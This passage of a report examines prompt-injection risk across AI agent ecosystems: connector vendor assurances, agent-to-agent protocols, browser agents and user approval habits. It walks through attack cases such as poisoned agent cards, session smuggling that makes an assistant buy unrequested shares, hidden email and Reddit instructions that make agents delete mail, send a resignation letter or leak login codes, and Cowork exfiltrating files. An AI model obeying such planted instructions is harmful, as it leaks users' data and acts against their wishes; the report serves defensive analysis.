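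But Ox's research led to more than ten registered flaws of high or critical severity in separate products. Because so many developers had already failed to make the check, a safer default in the official kits would probably have prevented more harm than a warning. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the American intelligence agency, calls for both careful implementation and coding, and clearer protocol specifications and better validation tools. Until the defaults change, a connector's vendor should tell customers which inputs it checks itself.

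### A vendor's statement of assurance

A vendor could put its claims into a short document for customers. For the sales firm's connector, with invented entries, it might look like this:

| Subject | What the vendor states | How the firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | We sign every release, and our hosted service keeps you on a numbered version until you choose to move | Verify the signature, and that it belongs to the company behind the database |
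| Descriptions | This is the full text of every tool description, with its hash | Have the client compare hashes each time it requests the list |
| Changes | We give thirty days' notice before changing a description or what a tool does, except for urgent security fixes | Block any changed description until someone approves it |
| Credentials | The connector works with a credential that can read one record at a time | Try a bulk export with that credential |
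| Read-only mode | The server starts in read-only mode and refuses all changes to records | Try to change a record |
| Third-party text | Strangers can write only in the contact-form field, which we return separately and can leave out | Send a test message through the form and see where it appears |

The firm can verify most of these claims itself. With a hosted connector, it can compare the descriptions it receives with the published text, but it has to trust the vendor about which code is running. An outside auditor could reduce that uncertainty by checking how the vendor releases new versions.

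A narrow credential is the most valuable entry because it limits the damage even if the vendor is wrong about its code. The service behind the connector, such as the customer database, has to enforce the limit. If the service offers only a key with full access, the connector can restrict its own requests, but an attacker who takes over the connector gets full access to the service.

Read-only mode prevents an injected instruction from deleting or falsifying records through the connector, but not from stealing them, since the agent can read a record and send it out with another tool. According to the maintainers' blog, only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which is why the table lists it as the default. In another GitHub product, the MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions makes the changes, and a gateway controls which tools the agent can see. The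 Agentic AI Foundation cites this arrangement as an example of keeping reading and writing separate.

Labelling third-party text matters most to customers who enforce rules outside the model. A model may overlook a label, but a system such as CaMeL could use it to forbid payments to an account number from the contact form while allowing payments to one the firm's staff entered. Without the label, the system would have to distrust the whole record and block more legitimate work. A vendor that labels a field safe when strangers can write to it would do more harm than one that leaves the field unlabelled.

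### Vendors who cannot make these promises

Many MCP servers have no company behind them that could sign such a statement. The protocol's design principles include making servers "extremely easy to build" (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which has helped programmers publish thousands of them, often for very few users. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, and about half had none. More than 2,500 registry entries pointed to code repositories that no longer existed.

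A volunteer can sign releases and write honest descriptions with little effort. Promising thirty days' notice is harder, because the maintainer of a free package usually does not know who has installed it. Fixing security flaws promptly requires someone to be available for years. A volunteer who writes a connector to a company's service cannot make that company issue narrower credentials. Open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty, and EU law largely exempts open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

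A business can't reasonably expect a hobbyist to take responsibility for its customer database. If the sales firm wants to use a hobbyist's connector, it can vouch for the connector in the vendor's place by copying the code, reviewing it and the tool descriptions, and running its own copy. For a small server this may take a few days, and someone has to repeat the review before each upgrade.

A firm that cannot do this should plan for the connector to become malicious. A narrow credential would limit which records the connector could reach, but that would not be enough if it shared an agent with other tools. Invariant Labs' number-adding tool, for example, redirected email without any access to the email account. The firm would need to run the connector in a separate agent, with no access to the customer database or outgoing mail, and treat that agent's output as untrusted text.

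## How far can an agent rely on another organisation's agent?

Most connectors run ordinary code, but another company's agent runs on a language model, so a hidden instruction can hijack it just as it can hijack the firm's own assistant. Suppose a customer asks the sales firm for forty pumps, and the assistant needs to ask the manufacturer's agent for a price and a delivery date.

### How two agents exchange work

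The two agents could communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025. A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, according to *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide by Ghumare (2026) on the Agentic AI Foundation's website. The Linux Foundation reported in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026.

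The pump enquiry would go like this:

1. The manufacturer publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, its network address, the login methods it accepts and its skills, each with a description and perhaps some example requests. The assistant fetches the card from that address or gets it from a catalogue.
2. The assistant decides whether the agent suits the task. A2A has no formal way to define a skill, so this takes either a model that reads the descriptions or a routing table that the firm writes itself.
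3. The firm obtains a credential from the manufacturer outside the protocol, and the harness attaches it to every request. The manufacturer's server must check the credential each time, then applies its own rules about what the caller may do.
4. The assistant sends a message asking for the price and delivery date of forty pumps. The manufacturer's agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". It can pause the task to ask for more information or for an authorisation.
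5. The agent returns its answer as text, a file or structured data, and the harness adds this to the text that the assistant's model reads.

The assistant cannot see how the other agent reached its answer. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* describes agents as typically "opaque" because they do not share their memory or tools. Companies can therefore work together without revealing how their systems are built, but the firm cannot inspect the manufacturer's model, prompt or tools, or find out what text from strangers the manufacturer's agent has read.

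### What a signed card proves

A company can sign its agent card. It converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and signs this text with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the card.

This protects against forgery. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that someone who tampers with a card could redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise false capabilities. But signing and checking are separate options in AG2, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also makes signatures optional, so the manufacturer's signature protects the firm only if the firm's client checks it.

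Ghumare points out that a valid signature establishes the card's integrity, but that the firm must still decide whether to trust the signer. An impostor whose domain name differs from the manufacturer's by one letter could sign its own card with its own key, and the card would pass the check. The firm can prevent this by keeping a list of the keys it accepts.

With the right key, the firm can verify that the manufacturer issued the card, and the encrypted connection confirms that replies come from the server named on it. The firm cannot tell from either check whether the agent read a hostile instruction an hour earlier. The manufacturer could also replace the model behind the agent without changing the card.

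A correctly signed card can still contain an injection, just as a tool description can. In *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a demonstration by the test equipment maker Keysight, a booking system copied the cards of all the agents it knew into its model's prompt. Instructions in a poisoned card could influence how the model planned the booking. The conference talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* identifies the same weakness.

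An attacker may not need to put an instruction in the card. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes how someone who has taken over one agent could exaggerate its skills in its card so that other agents send it their tasks. A filter that looks for commands would miss a card that contains only exaggerated claims. The firm could avoid both attacks by choosing its suppliers' agents itself and keeping the text of their cards out of the prompt.

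The protocol's developers warn about these risks in A2A Project's *a2a-samples*, a collection of example code. It tells developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, along with its card, messages, results and task statuses. The specification's security section, however, covers encryption, access control and input validation but does not mention prompt injection. Another passage in the specification requires developers to sanitise users' content against "injection attacks" but does not explain how.

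### Session smuggling

A remote agent can also attack during the conversation. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated what it calls agent session smuggling. Unit 42 built a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio and a tool for buying shares, and connected it through A2A to a malicious research assistant.

In one demonstration, the user looked at his portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the request and the final news summary.

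In the other demonstration, the research assistant added instructions to its replies, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The user still received the news summary. The researchers could see the extra exchanges in a developer's window, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final answer.

Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A. An agent may need to ask questions before it can finish a task, and the protocol has a task state for this. The attack works because the client agent trusts the questions. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it, and its two demonstrations do not show how often it would succeed. Newer models may well resist it better, as they did other injections in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. But a remote agent, unlike a hostile email, can change its approach after each refusal.

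### The pump enquiry goes wrong

The same thing can happen to the sales firm even if the manufacturer is not malicious. The manufacturer's agent might read a parts supplier's datasheet containing a hidden instruction to collect customer lists from anyone who asks for a price. When the sales firm's assistant asks about forty pumps, the agent replies that it can offer a discount if it knows which other customers buy pumps and what they pay. The card's signature is valid, the credential is correct and the question sounds commercial.

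Among other defences, Unit 42 suggests comparing each message from the remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts from that request. That might have stopped the share purchase, since buying shares is a different activity from summarising news. The check is less likely to catch a question on the same topic as the request, such as one about pump prices when the user's enquiry is also about pump prices.

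Limiting what the assistant can disclose would be a better protection. The firm's harness could open a new session for each enquiry, in which the model receives only the product code and quantity and has no access to the customer database. The manufacturer's agent could then ask any number of questions without learning about other customers. Unit 42's preferred defence is human approval through a channel that the model cannot influence, which would suit the next step, when the firm places an order.

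### How an injection spreads

An injection can also travel from agent to agent, as it did in the job-applicant experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues. All the agents in that experiment belonged to one system, so one company could have separated instructions from data throughout. No single company can do that when the agents in a chain belong to different companies.

Whether an injection dies out depends on how many agents each one writes to, as well as on how well the models resist. Suppose a hostile message tells every agent that reads it to forward it. If an agent writes to m others, and each of them obeys with probability p, one hijacked agent will on average hijack

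R = m × p

others. Take the 2% from the sales firm's invented contract as p. If each agent writes to ten others, R is 0.2, and the message reaches only 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 agents on average, including the one where it started. If each agent writes to a hundred, R is 2, and the number of newly hijacked agents doubles at every step until few new ones are left. The models are equally resistant in both cases.

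The real pattern would probably be more uneven. Agents built on the same model may all obey the same wording, so p could be close to 1 among them. A company has little control over other companies' models, but it can reduce m by restricting which agents its own agent may write to.

### Which claims can cross the boundary

The manufacturer could offer the firm evidence about several things, and the firm could offer similar evidence in return:

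| Claim | Possible evidence | What it would establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signed card and a key the firm already knows | The card comes from the manufacturer | Whether an attacker has hijacked the agent |
| Delegated authority | A credential limited to certain skills | What the manufacturer's server will let the assistant do | Whether the assistant's request reflects what the firm wants |
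| The user's authorisation | A record signed by the salesperson | The salesperson approved these terms | Whether he or she understood them |
| Resistance to injection | A test report signed by an auditor | How a particular version performed against particular attacks | Whether that version is the one now answering |

A2A already supports limits on authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a card can state which permissions each skill requires. The manufacturer could issue the firm a credential for requesting quotations but not for placing orders. Such limits mainly protect the company that enforces them. If an attacker hijacked the sales assistant, the manufacturer would refuse its orders, but the credential would not stop the manufacturer's agent from asking for the firm's customer list. The firm needs its own limits to protect that list. It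 also needs them when a customer's agent writes to the assistant, which should then be able to reach only that customer's record.

*Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), written before version 1.0, criticised the protocol for overly broad permissions, weak control over how long credentials remained valid and missing consent steps. In version 1.0, an agent can pause during a task to request authorisation and explain what it needs. The credential should go directly to that agent, because every agent in a chain of messages could otherwise read it. Ghumare adds that the pause does not itself grant authorisation, and that an agent must not assume a credential from one pause covers later messages.

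A signed mandate would give the manufacturer evidence of what a person at the firm had approved. The Agent Payments Protocol uses such records for purchases, though Ghumare notes that payment authorisation runs alongside A2A and is not part of it. The salesperson might sign a record allowing the assistant to buy up to forty pumps from this manufacturer for at most $20,000 before Friday. If an injection made the assistant order four hundred, the manufacturer could compare the order with the record and refuse it.

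The mandate's value depends on its wording and on what the salesperson sees before signing it. A mandate to "buy whatever the customer needs" would leave a hijacked assistant free to order almost anything. If the assistant writes the summary on the approval screen, an injection could also mislead the salesperson into signing the wrong terms. The screen should take the quantity, price and recipient directly from the record the salesperson is about to sign.

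Test evidence is harder to pass between organisations. An extension to A2A could carry a test report, but AGNTCY quotes the protocol's guidance to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted input. If an auditor signed the report, the firm could be more confident that the manufacturer had not made up the results. The firm still could not tell whether the agent uses the tested model, prompt and tools, because it cannot see any of them. The test might also have measured the wrong harm, since the manufacturer cares most about leaks of its own data, while the firm needs to know how often a hijacked agent sends hostile requests to its callers.

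### What reliance costs, and what refusing it costs

The firm could refuse to deal with outside agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to have their agents reject requests from outside their trust boundary. A salesperson at the firm would then have to email the manufacturer for every quotation. This would be slower, and the risk would return if the assistant read the manufacturer's reply in the inbox.

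The firm could instead connect the agents without relying on anything the manufacturer's agent claims. The harness would accept only a product code, a price, a quantity and a date, in fields too narrow to hold an instruction. It would also reject any price far outside the usual range, though a false but plausible price would still get through. The firm would miss anything that does not fit these fields, such as an offer of a similar pump that could arrive a week earlier, unless a salesperson reads it.

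Relying on attested claims would allow more automation. The assistant could discuss alternatives, share the customer's requirements and place orders without waiting for a person. The firm would have to maintain a list of keys, manage credentials for every supplier and ask for new test reports whenever a supplier changes its agent. It would also take on part of each supplier's risk. If the firm relied on fifty suppliers' agents, and each had a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would be hijacked is

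1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The 1% figure is invented, and suppliers that bought the same agent product might fail together. But the total risk grows with every supplier, even if each one's evidence is good.

Some of these claims are riskier to rely on than others. If the firm uses a signature to decide which agents may open a session, a hijacked supplier agent can only talk to an assistant that knows a product code and a quantity. If the firm uses a test report as a reason to give the session access to the customer database, the same hijacking could expose the customer list. The firm can therefore use identity and mandates to decide whom to deal with and which orders to accept, but it should keep its limits on data and spending even for suppliers it trusts.

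## What changes when one company supplies the model and the browser?

The sales firm could avoid much of the work of checking its suppliers by buying a finished product. A browser agent works in the salesperson's own browser, using accounts that are already logged in. It can read webmail, look up a customer and fill in an order form without connectors. A company that trains the model and sells the agent also controls the safeguards and default permissions. It can test attacks on the same combination its users run, and it could make the end-to-end claim that nobody made for the sales assistant.

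Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such agents, but they control different amounts of the product. Google owns both the Gemini models and the Chrome browser, while Anthropic supplies an extension for Chrome. OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and announced its retirement in July 2026.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic first offered its extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards, across 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

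With new safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. Users could also choose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked for confirmation before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data. Anthropic ran its tests in an autonomous mode with fewer confirmations, so the figures don't depend much on users being alert.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a different test. An automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, out of those the model encountered.

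| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards had more than halved the attack success rate in Anthropic's first test, but here they cut it by less than a quarter. The November safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by about 80% in November's test, but *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that they only reduced the success rate from 17.6% to 16.7% against newer attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic changed its grading and the model's settings over this period, so the success rates are not strictly comparable across tests. Still, each set of safeguards worked much better against the attacks in its first test than against later ones.

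The extension is now available on every paid plan, although Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still describes the Chrome version as a beta. Claude can approve its own actions after a classifier compares each one with the user's request, and users can switch this off. Anthropic blocked financial sites during the pilot, but they now require only the user's permission.

In Anthropic's tests, the current safeguards stopped every browser attack on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports a 0.3% success rate for attacks on Fable 5, with all the successes in low-severity scenarios.

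### ChatGPT after Atlas

Atlas let users limit the damage from an injection by running the agent in logged-out mode, where it could not use existing cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a site. A hostile page could still mislead the agent, but could not make it read a mailbox unless the user approved a login. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* adds that the agent could not download files, install extensions or run code in the browser. On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Fortune (2025) reported that users shared successful injections against Atlas soon after the launch, despite these measures.

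In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker that the company had built to find such injections first. The attacker writes a hostile instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the browser agent would reason and act in response. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. Like GPT-Red, it learned from its own successes and failures.

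In one attack, an email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against attacks found in this way and released it to all Atlas users. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the email and warned the user.

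OpenAI could do this because it owned both the model and the browser. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's full reasoning, and a deployer that buys its model from another company usually cannot retrain it. Even so, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Users learned that one attack no longer worked, but OpenAI did not publish an attack success rate for Atlas, and a spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

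OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI moved the agent's functions to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and to a Chrome extension. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* reports that OpenAI expanded both on 31 July.

The protections have changed along with the product. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Codex Chrome extension*, the coding agent Codex asks before it interacts with each new website in Chrome. Users can turn these prompts off, but OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk". The agent must still ask each time before it reads the browsing history. For public pages, OpenAI recommends the app's own browser, which does not use the Chrome profile and its logins.

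OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) also introduces auto-review, in which a model examines important actions before they happen. OpenAI describes auto-review as applying to connected tools and APIs, so it may not cover an ordinary click on a web page.

### Gemini in Chrome

Google has put more emphasis on limits outside the model that reads the web. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action the main model proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly.

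The second limit restricts which origins (roughly, individual websites) the agent can use. For each task, a separate check divides relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. For example, if a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might read the recipe site and fill a basket at the supermarket's site. Chrome can withhold content from any other site, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent is reading. An injection in the recipe should not be able to send the agent to the user's mailbox.

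Chrome also lets the model write only known, public web addresses, to keep the agent from leaking data in an address. In *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), OpenAI also announced safeguards against such leaks.

These limits work best when the attack needs a site unrelated to the task. If a salesperson asks the agent to answer an email, the agent must be allowed to type in the mailbox. A stranger could send a message asking it to forward other emails, and it could do so without leaving the site. The critic might reject the forwarding, but that depends on another model's judgement. If the task were to buy a pump and a false product review persuaded the agent to put the wrong one in the basket, the critic would have even less reason to reject the action.

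Parker says that Chrome initially implemented a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and write. The agent also asks for confirmation before it visits certain sensitive sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. Google tests the system with automated attacks, but Parker does not give a success rate.

Google released the resulting feature, auto browse, as a preview to paying US subscribers on 28 January 2026, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026). Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* still calls it experimental and says Google is releasing it gradually.

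### Does any company answer for the whole product?

Anthropic comes closest to assuring the whole product. It says it tested the safeguards "to ensure that Claude in Chrome is safe to use for browser-based work", and it supports that claim with tests of the model and safeguards together.

Anthropic is more cautious on its help page, where it says that the risk "is not zero", strongly advises against using the agent with work accounts that contain sensitive company data, and makes users responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf. In the announcement, however, it recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, many of which contain such data. The sales firm could not treat the announcement as an assurance for using the agent with its customer database.

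Google's statements also differ. Google Cloud, which sells to businesses, says the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. The consumer help page says the safeguards do not guarantee protection and that the most important defence is for users to monitor the agent. Google also tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions". The help page's position is easier to defend, because a model that judges actions from descriptions will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI tells Codex users to review a website before they let the agent continue.

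None of the three companies therefore makes a full end-to-end claim, but they are well placed to make narrower ones. Google could promise that, in a given version of Chrome, the agent cannot open a site outside the approved set. Anthropic could state how often attacks caused serious harm with the default settings, and on which kinds of site. Willison would not accept a low rate, since he considers 99% protection a failing grade in application security, where attackers keep looking for the remaining 1%. A firm might still accept it for research on public websites, where the agent has access to little worth stealing.

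### Comet and the disputed repair

Perplexity makes the Comet browser but relies on other companies' models. *Agentic Browser Security*, published by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib in August 2025, describes a successful attack on Comet. Both authors work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

The attack began with instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could use them to take over the account.

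According to Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, Comet gave the model the text of the page without distinguishing it from the user's request. Perplexity controlled that part of the product, so divided ownership of the model and browser did not cause the flaw. Summarising a Reddit page does not require Gmail, so limiting Comet's access to sites like Google's during that task could have stopped the attack whichever model Comet used.

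Brave reported the problem on 25 July. Perplexity made a first repair two days later, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared fixed, and Brave published its account a week later. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib then added that further tests showed Perplexity still had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here". PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the vulnerability was fixed and that the company had worked with Brave to repair it. PPC Land also reports that Brave found a new attack route through screenshots two months later.

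Both companies may have been right about different things. A repair can stop the published attack while a variation still works, and users cannot tell from the word "fixed" which of the two the company has tested. If Perplexity had developed the model itself, it could have changed the browser and also trained the model against Brave's variations, as OpenAI did with attacks on Atlas.

### What the owner does not control

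Anyone can write a web page, and many trusted sites let anyone add a comment or review. An integrated company can collect such text and train its model against it, but it cannot vouch for what its agent will read in the future. A list of approved sites does not solve this, since the firm would have to approve its webmail, which receives messages from strangers every day.

Users also choose which accounts to log in to, which determines what a hijacked agent could reach. A firm that buys the agent for its staff can restrict the sites it may visit and set up browser profiles without sensitive accounts. The firm is therefore still responsible for part of the deployer's work, even if it builds nothing.

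In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that another browser extension could control Claude in Chrome, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's email, documents or calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), a second company, Manifold Security, found that another extension could still start these tasks by imitating the user's click. By default at the time, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had turned approvals off, the task ran silently.

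Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem in the ClaudeBleed report, which it later marked as resolved. Manifold found the same code in the version current on 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version itself and confirmed the flaw, and it knew of no patch as of 14 July.

Anthropic's published attack rates cover attacks that use hostile text the model reads, so they would not reveal this flaw. The fault was in the extension, and Manifold reproduced it with three different Claude models. The newer classifier that compares actions with the user's request may not help much either, because the other extension has forged that request.

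Even Google, which controls Chrome's extension system, has had a similar problem. *Are AI Browsers Safe?*, an online guide, describes a flaw that let a malicious extension take over Gemini's side panel and use the camera and microphone. Google fixed it in early 2026.

### A single owner and an outside check

A company that supplies both the model and the browser can fix flaws more easily, because it can change the model, the safeguards or the browser agent without negotiating with anyone. Customers also have only one company to ask when something goes wrong, and that company cannot blame a separate model supplier.

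But the company also writes the attacks, grades the results, decides which successes are minor and declares flaws resolved. A deployer that buys its model from another company at least has a reason to question the provider's figures, because its own product depends on them. Anthropic has no such outside buyer between its model team and its extension team. Outsiders showed that the ClaudeBleed repair was incomplete, and an outsider had to inspect the extension to learn that "resolved" did not mean the code had changed.

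Splitting the model and browser between companies does not guarantee a better check. Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques Trail of Bits found that could extract private information from Gmail. Brave's attack after the launch also reached Gmail, so an audit can find a class of flaw without ensuring that the company removes all of it.

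Outside checks can still improve products beyond the one under test. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, though he has an interest in saying so. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches of its agent's security boundaries, but it does not tell customers how many attempts failed.

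An integrated company could keep the advantages of single ownership and let someone else judge the result. It would have to give auditors the version its users run, with the default settings, and let them choose the attacks and publish the failures. The auditors should retest after each repair, using variations of the attack as well as the original. For the sales firm, an independent result of 1% on webmail would be more useful than the supplier's 0% on attacks it chose itself.

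## How much of the risk falls on the end user?

The sales firm can ask for an independent test before it buys a browser agent and hire someone to interpret the result, but someone who uses an assistant at home usually can't do either. She still does the deployer's work, probably without knowing it, because she decides which accounts the assistant can reach, which connectors it uses and when it has to ask her before acting.

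### Three reasonable choices

Suppose a retired teacher uses Claude to keep up with her correspondence and starts by connecting her email. According to Anthropic's guide to connectors, Claude inherits her permissions in the connected service and may be able to change data there as well as read it. Her mailbox contains tax letters, hospital appointments and password reset emails for her other accounts.

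She then adds a custom connector for her walking club's noticeboard, where any member can post. Anthropic has not verified such connectors. Anthropic's *User terms* tell her to review the connector's permissions, connect only to servers from trusted organisations and watch for unexpected behaviour.

After a week of approving every reply, a user sets the tool that sends email to "Always allow". According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, auto mode does not check connector tools with this setting unless the connector marks them as destructive. Whether the email tool is marked that way depends on its vendor.

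The assistant now has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Someone could write a post on the noticeboard telling it to find her latest tax letter and send it to a stranger. The email company and the connector's vendor cannot see each other's products, so neither could have reviewed the combination. The assistant's supplier is better placed to review it, because it stores the list of connectors and the permission settings. When she clicks "Always allow", the supplier could warn her that the assistant will be able to send private mail to strangers without asking.

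An employee might have had more protection. Anthropic lets the owners of a company account allow a connector to read email but not send it, and employees cannot override this. OpenAI lets only administrators add custom tools to business workspaces, partly to prevent ordinary users from adding unvetted ones by accident, according to its *App Security Whitepaper*. But personal Plus and Pro accounts are also eligible for the feature that accepts such tools, according to OpenAI's guide, *ChatGPT Developer mode*. OpenAI calls the feature "powerful but dangerous", intends it for developers and tells users to watch for prompt injections. An employee who is not allowed to add a tool at work could therefore add it to a personal account.

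### Watching for suspicious actions

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, as a research preview on 12 January 2026. Its help page told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it was unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". He still thought Anthropic was being honest about the risk.

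Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a file theft that shows how hard this advice is to follow. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a document from the internet that is supposed to help Claude analyse them. The document contains instructions in white, one-point text. When the user asks for the analysis, Cowork follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate, including parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's account.

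Cowork never asked for approval. The user could have expanded a panel to read the command, but would have needed to understand it and stop it before it finished. Claude was also supposed to read the loan estimate, so its choice of file did not reveal the attack.

The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a different scenario, PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, also got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same weakness. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response.

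Anthropic now gives more specific advice on its help page, telling users to look for patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they did not mention, rather than expect to check every command. That is more realistic, but it would not have exposed the theft of a file the user had asked Claude to analyse. Cowork can run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off. Anthropic advises against giving these tasks sensitive data or letting them send messages, because nobody can watch them run.

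Some organisations pass the suppliers' advice on to their own users. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells users to watch what Claude does and reminds them that they are responsible for it. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that users may not fully understand how much access they are granting.

Approval prompts do not help if the supplier has misjudged which actions need them. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, even though opening such a message could leak data to an attacker. Even a user who read every prompt would not have been asked to approve the email.

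### How often people approve

Most figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. In February 2026, Anthropic studied how much autonomy its users allowed. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, this rose to more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which people interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%.

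Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect experienced users switching from checking every step to watching for trouble, rather than becoming careless. Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default, so some users may have been changing a setting they never wanted (study text reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These rates don't prove that people approve without reading, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

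Many approval prompts are hard for even a careful user to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

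### Planted dangers

A better test of attention is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a practice environment. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

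Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a person review what the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the two seem to miss some of the same dangers.

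Anthropic used these results to promote auto mode, and its testers may have cared less than people whose own files were at stake, but they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated. The experiment also did not test whether they would recognise an injection that produced an ordinary-looking request.

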